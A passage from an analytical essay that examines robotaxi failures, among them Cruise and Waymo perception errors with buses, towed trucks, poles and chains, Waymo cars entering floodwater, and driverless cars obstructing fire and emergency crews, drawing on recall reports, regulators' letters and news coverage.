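These scores are not enough to judge robotaxis, because the participants named objects in still pictures, whereas a robotaxi uses several kinds of sensor, often with a map, and takes many readings a second. Nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to stop, so the experiments did not test for planning errors like those in the school bus case.

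*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's error consistency with people (κ) must approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose people get 75% of a set of pictures right, a machine gets 99.9% right, and the machine errs only on pictures that people also get wrong. Observed agreement is 75.1%, the agreement expected by chance is 74.95%, and κ is only about 0.006, even though the machine never makes a non-human error. A robotaxi that is right nearly all the time could get a similar score for the same reason.

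Two observers can be equally accurate and still make mistakes on different cases, so a low error rate doesn't determine which errors remain.

Robotaxis from one company usually run the same software, so their errors should overlap far more than those of separately designed networks. If 1,000 human drivers each misread 1% of odd junctions, about ten of them will go wrong at any one such junction. If 1,000 robotaxis with identical software have the same error rate, none will go wrong at most of these junctions, but all of them may go wrong at one in a hundred. This looks bizarre to anyone who lives near a junction where every car fails. The repetition is evidence that the cars are copies of one another, but the error they share can be an ordinary one.

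The table applies the attentive and competent standard to each kind of error.

| Kind of error | Human rate | Non-human? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a stopped school bus | 0.55 passings per bus per day in 2026 (School Bus Fleet) | Only in its cause | People do it often, but Waymo's cars had stopped and then moved off because of a software priority |
| Entering shallow floodwater | 84% of 154 drivers at one Australian site in 2015 (Gissing and colleagues) | No | Most drivers did it in daylight, past a sign |
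| Entering deep floodwater | Vehicles account for 23% to 37% of US flood deaths a year, 2023–2025 (National Weather Service); no rate per driver | Undecided | Deaths don't show how many drivers saw the depth and turned back |
| Driving into a marked work zone | Known to happen; no rate per closure | Undecided | Crash counts miss people who drive through unharmed |
| Hitting a stopped emergency vehicle | Known to happen; no rate for unaided drivers | Undecided | The cited crashes involved driver assistance |
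| Moving off with a struck person underneath | Known among hit-and-run drivers; no rate | Yes, provisionally | An attentive driver would stop and check |
| One error repeated across a fleet | People vary, so their errors spread out | Only as a pattern | Each single error may be ordinary |

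## Perception errors: towed trucks, poles, chains and long buses

Between 2022 and 2024, robotaxis from Cruise and Waymo hit a city bus, a pickup truck on a tow hook, a telephone pole, and a series of gates and chains. In *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), a letter to Waymo, NHTSA wrote that several of the company's collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". That standard is roughly right, though it reflects the regulator's judgement rather than a measured human error rate. From the recall reports on these collisions, we can partly work out how a car can detect an object and still drive into it.

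### From laser points to tracked objects

A lidar reading of a street is a cloud of points, each marking a spot on a surface. The software groups points that seem to belong together, matches them with the camera images and draws a box around each group. A neural network then labels each box. In a common design, it scores every category it has learned, and the scores add up to 100%. A pickup truck might get 92% for "car or truck", 5% for "trailer" and 3% for everything else.

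The scores add up to 100% even if the object belongs to none of the categories. Engineers can add a category for unknown objects, but the network still has to put the right things in it. Koopman told ABC15, a television station in Phoenix, that a system faced with something it has no example of "often has false confidence and just makes something up".

The car also needs to know how each object is moving, so the software links the boxes from one moment to the next. This is called tracking. A simple tracker predicts where an object should be by now, compares that with the latest measurement, and settles somewhere in between:

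new estimate = prediction + *k* × (measurement − prediction)

Here *k* is a number between 0 and 1. If the tracker predicts that a van is 20 metres ahead, the sensors measure 18 metres and *k* is 0.5, the new estimate is 19 metres. A low *k* smooths out noisy readings but makes the tracker slower to detect that the van has braked. If a lorry hides the van, the tracker has no measurement and relies only on its prediction.

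A tracker can drop an object, as Cruise's software did with the pedestrian under its car, or keep it but make wrong assumptions about it. Many of those assumptions depend on how the software has labelled the object. For example, it may predict that a truck will travel the way it is facing, but that a pedestrian could turn on the spot. The software can therefore badly mispredict an unusual object's next move even if the sensors measure the object to within centimetres.

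### A bus with a hidden front

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. Koopman and Widen attribute the crash to software disregarding the back half of the bus. Cruise's own account is more detailed and supports a different explanation.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software calculated that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would move forward with it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 miles an hour.

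Some invented figures show how quickly such an error grows. Suppose the bus is travelling at 20 miles an hour, or about 9 metres a second, and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. After two seconds it has travelled 12 metres. Software that assumes a steady speed would predict 18 metres, so the car would have six metres less room than planned.

Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car had recognised that the bus could bend. With a cruder tracker that treated the rear section as a plain box, the car would probably have braked sooner. Cruise had introduced the faulty feature in a software release ten weeks before the crash.

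The closest of the five explanations is that the car recognised the bus but failed to infer what followed from it. Supplying the correct label would not have helped, because the car already had it. The software also had some common sense, since it assumed that the front of the bus still existed while out of sight and that the rear would follow the front. But it did not infer that if the rear was slowing, the front must be slowing too. A person driving behind a long bus often can't see the front, and brakes because the back is getting closer.

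Nobody was hurt. Cruise called the damage to its car's front fender minor, while Claims Journal (2023) called it moderate. Cruise updated all 300 affected systems within two days. It had found no other collision with this cause in over a million driverless miles, and its simulations suggested that the crash needed a rare combination of positions, speed and timing. We can't learn much from the repair's later performance, because California suspended Cruise's driverless permits seven months later.

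### One pickup, two collisions

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's front wheels, now at the back, were turned to one side, so it didn't follow straight behind the truck. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the tow truck driving straight along a central turning lane, with the pickup sticking out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car came up behind it in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

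Waymo says the software incorrectly predicted how the pickup would move, but it has not published the prediction. The report emphasises that the pickup was "persistently not tracking behind the towing vehicle", so the software may have predicted that the pickup would swing into line behind the truck, as a trailer normally does after a turn, and leave the lane clear.

If so, this error resembles the bus crash, because the car gave more weight to a forecast based on how such vehicles usually move than to its readings of what the pickup was doing. A human driver might also expect the pickup to swing back into line, but after watching it stick out for several seconds, she would stop expecting that and keep her distance.

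The report does not establish whether the software misclassified the pickup as a truck moving under its own power, or recognised that it was being towed but failed to predict how that would affect its movement. The report leaves the space for the cause blank, as does the flood recall.

Neither car had passengers, nobody was injured, and the damage was limited to bumpers and a sensor, according to The Autopian's *Waymo robotaxis kept running after two cars hit same pickup truck*. Waymo began updating its 444 affected systems nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024. The second collision adds little evidence about the cars' understanding, since both ran software with the same defect. It does show that the first collision did not help the second car avoid the truck a few minutes later.

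### A pole without a kerb

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car was driving to collect a passenger in Phoenix when it pulled over in an alley and hit a wooden telephone pole at 8 miles an hour. Poles stood on both sides of the alley, level with the road and with no kerb in front of them, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles, according to The Robot Report.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to hold together for such a collision to be possible:

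- The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. Driving software needs something like this because its sensors also pick up plastic bags, long grass and steam from manholes, and a car that avoided all contact with these would keep getting stuck.

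The list may also explain why nobody had noticed the problem earlier. Most poles in a city stand behind a kerb, so a car that stays off kerbs avoids those poles too. It could pass thousands of them safely even if its software scored every one as harmless. A good record with poles is therefore weak evidence that the software represented them as hard.

The software may have misclassified the pole as something softer, or it may have labelled the pole correctly but lacked the information that poles are hard. People outside the car also contributed, because the map was missing an edge that Waymo's specifications called for.

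Waymo reported "some damage" to the car, but ABC17 News' *Waymo recalls driverless cars* described the damage as severe. The company changed both the software and the map, and all 672 affected cars had both changes by 6 June. The software change covered poles and "pole-like permanent objects" in general, so the engineers were aiming at more than wooden poles in alleys.

### Chains and gates

Eight days before the pole collision, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, partly because its cars had been hitting gates and chains. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers seven such collisions that NHTSA cited and nine more that Waymo disclosed, all between December 2022 and December 2024. None caused an injury.

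Chains are hard for lidar to detect because they are thin. Suppose neighbouring laser beams are a tenth of a degree apart vertically. At 30 metres the gap between them is about 5 centimetres, so a chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between two beams without reflecting either. At 10 metres the gap is less than 2 centimetres, and at least one beam should hit the chain. But the software may have only a thin row of points, which it could discard as noise. A person may not see the links from far away either, but a post on each side of a driveway is a good reason to look for a chain.

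This can't explain all the collisions, because a gate is large. Waymo attributes the collisions to either how its software detected the barrier or how it reacted to it. That leaves open the first four of the five explanations, and different collisions may have had different causes.

Waymo released a software fix on 7 November 2024, and the whole fleet had it by 26 December. The company claimed only that the fix had "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions. In July 2025 a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at the entrance to a car park, then moved forward at low speed and hit it, according to a crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The car had stopped for the arm, so a failure to sense it is unlikely to explain the collision.

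NHTSA closed the investigation that same month. By then it had found 367 reports, 109 of them involving crashes and one involving an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The agency cited the pole and barrier recalls and its own data analysis (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025).

### Braking for nothing

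Making a car more cautious about doubtful objects also makes it brake more often for harmless ones. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 doubtful objects, and only ten are solid. With one setting, the cars brake for nine of the ten solid objects and for 2% of the harmless ones, which is about 200 needless stops. If a more cautious setting makes them brake for the tenth solid object but also for 5% of the harmless ones, needless stops rise to about 500.

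Needless stops can hurt people. Sudden braking, often for phantom debris, was the most common cause of injury to people testing automated cars, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Preventing every collision with a chain could therefore make a fleet more dangerous if it requires enough extra stops.

Driver-assistance systems make both kinds of error. Engadget notes that Tesla faced a four-year NHTSA investigation into phantom braking, in which a car brakes for no apparent reason. For the opposite error, Koopman and Widen cite several deaths in crashes where a car using one such system drove underneath a heavy truck crossing its path.

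Koopman and Widen include such cases because a problem that occurs with a human supervisor might also occur without one. That is a good reason to test driverless cars for the same faults, but it does not show that driverless cars have them. The systems can differ in their sensors and software, and the maker of the system in the truck crashes says it intended drivers to avoid those situations. Each crash also required a failure by the driver, as with other supervised cars.

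### A missing concept or a missing category?

In these cases, the software may lack a concept, such as what towing is, or it may lack a category. Engineers can add a category by training the network on examples of pickups at odd angles.

Both readings predict that the cars will sometimes get new objects wrong, so they can be hard to tell apart. They differ on which new objects a car should handle after a repair. Someone who understands towing knows that whatever is on the hook goes where the truck pulls it, whether it is a pickup, a boat lying sideways or a garden shed. If Waymo's repair gave the software that general rule, the car should handle the boat and the shed without further training. If the repair only added a category, the car should handle other pickups towed at an angle but might fail on the shed.

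If the cars lack only object categories, their errors should become rarer as the fleet encounters more kinds of objects and engineers add categories for them. If they lack a concept, they should keep making new kinds of errors.

NHTSA's letter to Waymo lists a video from 13 May 2024 of a car in Phoenix repeatedly leaving its lane while following a towed tree. Waymo had finished its towed-vehicle update four months earlier. The incident is the closest thing to a test of whether the update taught the software about towing in general, and the car's behavior is what we would expect if it had not. However, the car swerved and did not hit anything, and the cause might have been different. For example, the tracker might have treated the moving branches as an obstacle that kept changing shape.

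The collision with a barrier arm in Los Angeles is weaker evidence for a missing concept. An arm across an entrance is a standard example of a gate, so hitting one after the update suggests that the repair was incomplete even for the kind of obstacle it targeted. A single low-speed contact is also compatible with a large overall improvement.

Neither reading explains the bus crash well. Cruise's software had a category for articulated vehicles and a rule about how they move, and the rule contributed to the crash. More examples of articulated buses might not have helped unless they included buses that braked while their fronts were hidden. The software might have done better with a general principle of trusting an object's measured movement over the forecast when the two conflict. That principle would also protect a car from objects it has no category for, although it wouldn't identify which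 of them are hard.

In practice, concepts and categories differ partly in degree. A category as broad as "anything attached to a moving vehicle" would cover many of the same cases as a concept of towing. Engineers could measure how broad a repair is by choosing some odd objects in advance, keeping them out of the training data, and counting the errors on them after each software release. The four recall reports contain no such results.

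## Floods, wet cement and fireworks: physical common sense about the road

Drivers can steer around a pole or a towed truck, but they have to drive on the road surface, and they normally trust it without thinking. They stop trusting it when they see floodwater, fresh cement or something burning in their lane. This takes little knowledge of physics. The depth of floodwater is hard to see, and the water can move a car. Fresh cement doesn't bear weight, and a burning object can set fire to a car that drives over it.

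A few more centimetres of floodwater can greatly reduce a car's grip on the road. Suppose a robotaxi weighs 2,200 kilograms and has a flat, watertight underside of 8 square metres, 15 centimetres above the road. Each centimetre of water above the underside supports 80 kilograms. At a depth of 35 centimetres, the water supports 1,600 kilograms and the tyres only 600. The car has lost nearly three quarters of its grip, so a modest current may push it sideways. At about 43 centimetres it floats. These figures are rough because real cars leak and have uneven undersides.

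A driver can't do this calculation at the wheel, but she only needs to know that deep water can carry a car away and roughly how deep this water is.

### How sensors register a wet road

Dry tarmac is rough, so it scatters a laser pulse in every direction and a little of the light returns to the lidar. Still water reflects more like a mirror. If the lidar sits 2 metres above the road, its pulses hit the water 20 metres ahead at an angle of only about 6 degrees, and most of the reflected light continues forwards, away from the lidar, which then records few or no points there. An open trench can leave a similar gap because the pulses pass over its near edge. Ripples and mud return more light, so a muddy flood may produce points that form a flat surface, much like a road.

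Radar works well in rain, but smooth water reflects most of its waves forward, away from the car. The waves hardly penetrate water, so radar can't measure its depth. A camera records reflections of the sky, lane markings that stop at the water's edge, and spray from other cars. At night it may record only a dark patch.

Falling rain can also scatter the lidar's light, according to WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026). Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told the station that this can momentarily confuse a Waymo car, and that robotaxis, like people, can struggle to judge how deep a puddle is.

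A film of water a millimetre thick and a pool half a metre deep can look the same on the surface, so a driver has to judge the depth from context. If a 15-centimetre kerb is under water, the water beside it is at least that deep. A driver may also notice that water reaches halfway up the wheels of a parked car, or that someone has got stuck there.

A robotaxi could estimate the depth of floodwater more exactly if its map stored the height of the road. Still water is level, so if the edge of the pool is at a height of 12.0 metres and the lowest point of the dip is at 11.4 metres, the water there is 60 centimetres deep. Engineers could program this calculation without giving the car any wider understanding of water. The calculation would be unreliable in a fast current, or where the flood had washed away part of the road. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater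 incidents* (2026) points out that shallow-looking water can hide both dangers from human drivers too.

### The car in Salado Creek

On the night of 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and the water washed it into Salado Creek. About two weeks earlier, floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo elsewhere in the city, as Clayton reported in *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). Cars with passengers had also got stuck in floods in Phoenix in September 2025, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*.

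Four days after the car went into the creek, Waymo's internal Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The recall report doesn't name San Antonio, but ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) cites sources who told ABC News that the flood there had prompted the recall.

According to the brief account in the report NHTSA published, the car met an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo described the defect similarly, saying a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such a flooded lane.

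This wording rules out a failure to detect the water. A broken sensor on one car is also unlikely to be the cause, since Waymo estimated that all 3,791 vehicles had the defect. The report doesn't mention a wrong map entry or an instruction from remote staff.

The car might still have detected the water too late. A car travelling at 40 miles an hour and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 40 metres to stop. If it had detected the water only 20 metres away, it would have entered the water at about 28 miles an hour. But "proceeded at reduced speed" is an odd way to describe a car that was trying to stop and ran out of room.

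That leaves two of the five explanations, missing knowledge of the consequences and a competing rule. The car's slowing is compatible with both. Software that represented water only as something slippery would slow the car to keep its grip and then drive through. Software that represented the danger might do the same if a rule against stopping outweighed that danger.

The word "untraversable" seems to favour the second explanation, since a lane is only untraversable because of what would happen to a car in it. But the word comes from a report written after the car had ended up in a creek, and the software may have had no such label. The reference to faster roads is better evidence. In a statement quoted by Traffic Technology Today, Waymo called the problem "specific to higher-speed roadways". If its cars stopped for the same water on slower roads, their software must have represented some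 reason to stop.

The software may have judged entering the lane less harmful than stopping because the lane was only "potentially" impassable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software gives the lane a 30% chance of being impassable and sets a penalty of 200 points for entering an impassable lane. The expected penalty for entering is then 60 points. If the penalty for stopping on a fast road is 80 points, the car goes in. It would have stopped if the software had put the chance at 50%, or the penalty for entering an impassable lane at 300. So the error could be a poor estimate of the water or of the harm.

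The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* gives a more definite diagnosis, that the car's decision system had no hard-stop condition for water. This claim isn't in the recall report. Even if true, it wouldn't settle the question, because a planner that weighs its options against each other can avoid deep water without an absolute rule against it.

In a flood, the current matters as well as the depth. NHTSA's recall acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), describes cars that slow and then drive into "standing water", but Waymo told Government Technology that the San Antonio car "was pulled into an active waterway". A car that measured depth perfectly might still misjudge a shallow but fast flow.

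### Weather limits and the storms that followed

On the day of the accident, Waymo applied interim weather and map limits for fast roads that were likely to flood. It also suspended service in San Antonio for weeks.

Limits like these depend on forecasts and alerts, but a blocked drain can flood one stretch of road in minutes. This happened in Atlanta on 20 May, when a weather station measured 4.27 inches (about 108 millimetres) of rain in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). An empty Waymo stalled on North Avenue with water up to its headlights.

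Waymo said the storm had developed too quickly. The car got stuck before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Because the weather limits hadn't kept the car off the road, it had to rely on its own handling of water.

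The same storm completely submerged several ordinary cars, so getting stuck in it was not a failure unique to driverless cars. Rachael Knudsen, a reporter riding in another Waymo that afternoon, had a more revealing experience. Her car got out of one pool of water and a few minutes later drove into another. She told WSB-TV that it "didn't appear to be slowing down as much as I would have expected". She said the second pool wasn't very deep, but it stranded her, and Waymo sent a human driver to take her home.

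Many people risk driving through shallow floodwater, as the Australian field study found, but a driver who had only just escaped one pool would probably be more careful at the next. Knudsen's car may have had no way to use its experience of the first pool, or it may not have detected the second in time.

At the time of the Atlanta incident, Waymo's interim remedy restricted where and when its cars drove, and the company had not yet released a final remedy for how they respond to floodwater. The Next Web's description of the incident as the failure of a software patch is therefore misleading.

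By 21 May Waymo had paused service in Atlanta and in the Texas cities of Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. It soon paused service in Nashville too, AccuWeather reported. Waymo said that its cars could handle heavy rain, but that it might pause them when the rain was intense or flash floods were possible.

In November some cars had the opposite problem. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that at least five Waymos became immobile on flooded streets when downtown San Francisco had its wettest 18 November since 1918. On Oak Street, where water was spouting from manholes, a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes other cars could still use (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026).

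A passenger elsewhere in the city, Amy Gutiérrez, sat at a flooded junction for half an hour while drivers honked. After several failed attempts, Waymo's remote staff got the car into the right-hand lane. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars that blocked junctions that day as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water.

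Stopping in front of water of unknown depth is sensible when a car has no other information, but on Oak Street other drivers' behaviour was a good clue to which lanes were passable. A more cautious threshold would keep more cars out of creeks, but it would also leave more cars blocking passable streets. To reduce both errors, the software needs to estimate depth better by making more use of kerbs, maps and other traffic.

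Waymo had apparently not released a final remedy by late November, although NHTSA had told it in May to file an amended report describing one. When Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on 23 November ahead of another storm, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) mentioned only the tighter weather limits and the company's work on further software safeguards.

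Waymo filed the recall over freeway construction zones later, but its remedy went further. According to its report to NHTSA, Waymo changed how the software recognised and prioritised those zones, and it began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. Six months after the flood recall, Waymo's main protection against floods was still to keep the cars away from the water.

### Wet cement, fallen wires and fireworks

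In August 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco drove into wet concrete and got stuck. Freshly levelled concrete is flat, grey and about the height of the road, so lidar may register it as a good driving surface, and its sheen looks like rain on tarmac. The important difference is stiffness, which no camera, radar or lidar can measure from a distance.

A person can't see how stiff concrete is either, but infers it from workers with trowels, wooden boards along the edge, or a missing stretch of old road. According to Koopman and Widen, the Cruise car had driven through a construction zone to reach the concrete, so it had passed at least some evidence that the surface ahead might be unfinished.

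Koopman and Widen also list the robotaxis that dragged fallen power lines and emergency tape down a street. A wire on the road is harder for lidar to detect than a chain hanging above the road, because lidar gets only a few points from the wire and they are almost level with the tarmac. A car that does detect the wire still needs to represent that it may be live and that it may wrap around a wheel. A driver who overlooks the wire can still take the tape as a reason to stop.

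On 4 July 2026, US Independence Day, two Waymos in San Francisco drove through lit fireworks. As Maxwell reported in *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), one of them continued through a firework exploding in the middle of a junction. Its passenger, Rose Peterson, filmed it and asked, "Are we on fire, dude?" The other car, which was empty, drove over a firework on Connecticut Street and caught fire. Nobody was hurt.

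Smoke appears on lidar as a thin cloud of points that keeps changing shape. It is reasonable for software to treat most such clouds as harmless, as it does steam from manholes. A firework's casing may be a small cardboard tube, which looks like litter that a car can safely drive over. It is dangerous because it is burning, but a camera can detect the flash without the software representing what fire does to a car.

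If a firework goes off when a car is already in the junction, driving on quickly may be safer than stopping beside it, and a human driver might do the same. But a careful driver would know that people light fireworks in the street on the Fourth of July, and would slow down at the first sparks ahead. The people who set off the fireworks created the hazard, but that doesn't explain why the cars failed to avoid it.

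### Which cases point to missing physical knowledge?

The table sorts the cases by the explanations that remain plausible. The last column is a judgement of how strongly each case suggests that the software lacked everyday knowledge of surfaces, water or fire.

| Case | Plausible explanations | Evidence of missing physical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Recognised without its consequences; outweighed by another rule | Strongest, but not conclusive |
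| Knudsen's ride in Atlanta, May 2026 | Any except people outside the car | Moderate |
| Wet concrete, August 2023 | Misclassified as road; recognised without its consequences | Moderate |
| Lit fireworks, July 2026 | Not sensed; misclassified as smoke or litter; recognised without its consequences; outweighed by another rule | Weak |
| Fallen power lines | Not sensed; misclassified; recognised without its consequences | Weak |

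The San Antonio case comes first because it is the only one where the operator has confirmed that the car detected the hazard. Even so, the fault may have been a bad weight in the software, which made the penalty for stopping on a fast road too high. The Oak Street case supports that explanation, because there the car stopped for water on a city street, where the penalty would be lower. But the comparison is loose, since Waymo may have changed the software in the seven months between the two events.

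The Atlanta case is some evidence against this explanation, because Knudsen's car drove into water more than once on city streets, where a penalty for stopping should have been lower. If the streets were slow and the car had detected the water, a failure to represent what water does would explain her ride better than a rule about fast roads. But she could observe only the car's behaviour, and a poor estimate of the water's depth would have looked the same to her.

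If common sense is defined broadly, to include applying knowledge at the right moment, it matters less which of the two explanations for the San Antonio incident is right. A driver who understood that the water might carry her car into a creek would stop despite the risk of stopping on a 40 mph road, unless traffic close behind left her no choice. The car either lacked that knowledge or gave it too little weight.

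The concrete case is weaker evidence because the software could have missed the construction zone and treated the surface as ordinary road, whether or not it could handle wet concrete it had recognised. As with the poles behind kerbs, an absence of such failures would also prove little, because a car that stayed out of construction zones would rarely meet wet concrete.

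## Fire scenes, blocked crews and police directions

Floods and wet concrete can damage a car, but a car can usually drive over a fire hose unharmed. A driver who stops short of the hose does so because she sees that it runs from a fire engine to a smoking house and infers that someone at the far end needs the water.

A driver may not know that California forbids driving over a fire hose. *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by San Francisco's fire, police and transport officials, cites that law. It also cites a $490 fine for failing to give way to emergency vehicles with lights and sirens, and a ban on stopping within 15 feet of a fire station's driveway.

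Drivers apply naive psychology to the things that people have left on the road. There is often room to drive round a flare, but a driver knows that somebody lit it and put it there, so she treats the road behind it as closed even if the lanes look empty. She also considers who will need the road next, since a ladder truck has to park near the building and an ambulance has to get out again.

Engineers can program a car to obey written laws, but no law specifies where along the kerb a fire crew will need to park its ladder truck. The car needs some idea of what the crew is doing, or at least has to move when they wave it away. An ADS could correctly label every parked engine, person and hose at a fire and still treat the space between them as free road.

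### San Francisco's reports in 2023

San Francisco firefighters record odd events in "Unusual Occurrence" reports. So many of these involved driverless cars that by June 2023 the department had renamed them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" reports, according to the local news site Mission Local (2023). The department had 55 of these reports by 8 August, most written since May, as Cruise and Waymo expanded.

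San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, that driverless cars had blocked fire stations, obstructed engines on their way to emergencies, hit or nearly hit crew members and equipment, and driven into active fire scenes. The city summarized her account in a later filing (San Francisco, 2023).

In several reports, Cruise cars drove toward fire hoses or onto them. On 22 January a firefighter shouted at a car that was advancing on hoses at a house fire, banged on its bonnet, and finally smashed a window to make it stop. Two days later another Cruise car stopped on a hose, between firefighters and their engine. The firefighters needed several minutes to reach an operator through the car's intercom, and several more passed before the car moved. On 9 May a Cruise car ran over hoses laid out in front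 of a fire station and caused several thousand dollars in damage.

A Waymo came close to doing the same on 9 February, after an explosion and fire at a garage. A police officer ordered the car to stay and put a lit flare in front of it, but it kept inching towards a hose full of pressurised water, as Mission Local (2023) reported from his body-camera footage. Officers eventually got the car into park in the middle of the junction. The slow creep suggests that the software had detected something ahead, but it apparently didn't take the flare or the officer's order to mean that the road was closed.

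On 5 August a Waymo parked between a fire engine and a burning car, and the crew had to carry a charged hose round it. Even a driver who knew nothing about firefighting would see that this was the wrong place to park.

Most of the reports don't describe how human drivers behaved in the same place, but one does. On 12 June a fire engine was reversing while a firefighter on foot guided it. Human drivers stopped, but a Cruise car kept coming. The firefighter had to get out of its way, and the engine, now without a guide, hit a parked car. This is some evidence that driverless cars fail where human drivers don't, but it is only one incident, and firefighters had no reason to file a report on a robotaxi that stopped properly.

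Other cars blocked fire stations. On 7 June a driverless car kept an engine inside its station for more than eight minutes while the crew talked remotely to a Waymo employee. A car that doesn't recognise a fire station may treat its driveway like any other. Engineers could prevent many of these stops by marking every station on the map, but the car still wouldn't understand why an engine might need to leave in a hurry.

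Cruise told Mission Local that it was constantly improving its technology, had a great relationship with the Fire Department and was proud of its safety record. A fire official agreed that the companies had tried to be good partners, but added that "they do not have a good product".

Waymo told the commission that it had trained 2,500 first responders, more than 900 of them in San Francisco. Nicholson and colleagues objected that the companies' training did not address the current problems. They wanted the cars to get better at detecting caution tape, cones and wires. They also noted that both companies had reviewed a sample of incidents and cited errors by their remote staff, so people outside the car caused at least part of the trouble.

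No one has definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person. In spring 2023 Mission Local reported that no car had run over a firefighter and no fire victim had suffered because a car was in the way, but attributed this to luck.

People still dispute how much the delays mattered. On 14 July a Cruise car occupied the space a ladder truck needed outside a burning apartment building full of people. The truck's crew waited 30 seconds, and the car did not move. Nicholson testified that a fire can double in size in a minute. At that rate, a fire would grow by about 41% in 30 seconds (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41). But nobody can rerun the fire without the car to measure the delay's effect, and crash statistics don't include delays like this.

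### The same problem in other cities

Three years later, the federal regulator made a similar complaint. In a letter to driverless-car developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. The letter said cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases".

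He also called the problem a "functional insufficiency". In safety engineering, this usually means a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. The letter named no company, but Waymo was clearly its main target, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

In the early hours of 1 March 2026, a gunman killed at least two people outside a bar in Austin, Texas. Footage shows a Waymo stopped sideways across the road, where it kept emergency vehicles from the scene until a police officer moved it, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026).

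In late May, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of crews heading to a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, DeLatte (2026) reports in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) describes the car as only partially blocking the road.

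None of these accounts explains why the cars had stopped. A San Francisco firefighter said in 2023 that robotaxis facing lights and sirens "just stop dead in the middle of the road". Drivers have to give way to an emergency vehicle so that it can get past, and software that had learned to stop for sirens, but not the reason for stopping, might block the vehicle's path. But a car waiting for remote staff, or unable to find a safe path, would look the same from outside. A panicking driver can also freeze in the road, but would normally move once an officer banged on the window. The Austin and Dallas cars stayed until somebody drove them away.

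A stopped car also obstructs crews less on a wider road. In June 2023 a Cruise car stopped a block from a mass shooting in San Francisco, and crews got past it in the next lane, according to Streetsblog California's *Advocates Call on Congress to Put the Brakes* (2023). The car may have made the same error as the one in Austin, but on a street with more room.

### A Zoox in the smoke

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) gives the clearest technical account of a car entering a fire scene. On 20 June 2026, one of the company's empty vehicles met heavy smoke, which hid a fire scene that crews had not marked off with cones. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from remote staff, and the crew put out cones that closed two of the three lanes. Quartz (2026) reported that this happened in Las Vegas and that the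 recall covered the entire fleet of 105 vehicles. Nobody was hurt.

Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", and left the space for the cause blank. NHTSA (2026) wrote in its acknowledgement of the recall that the software "may fail to detect" the smoke. The wording suggests a perception error, where the vehicle either didn't sense the smoke or sensed it and misclassified it. Misclassification seems more likely because lidar and cameras normally register thick smoke. The software may have treated it as something harmless, like steam.

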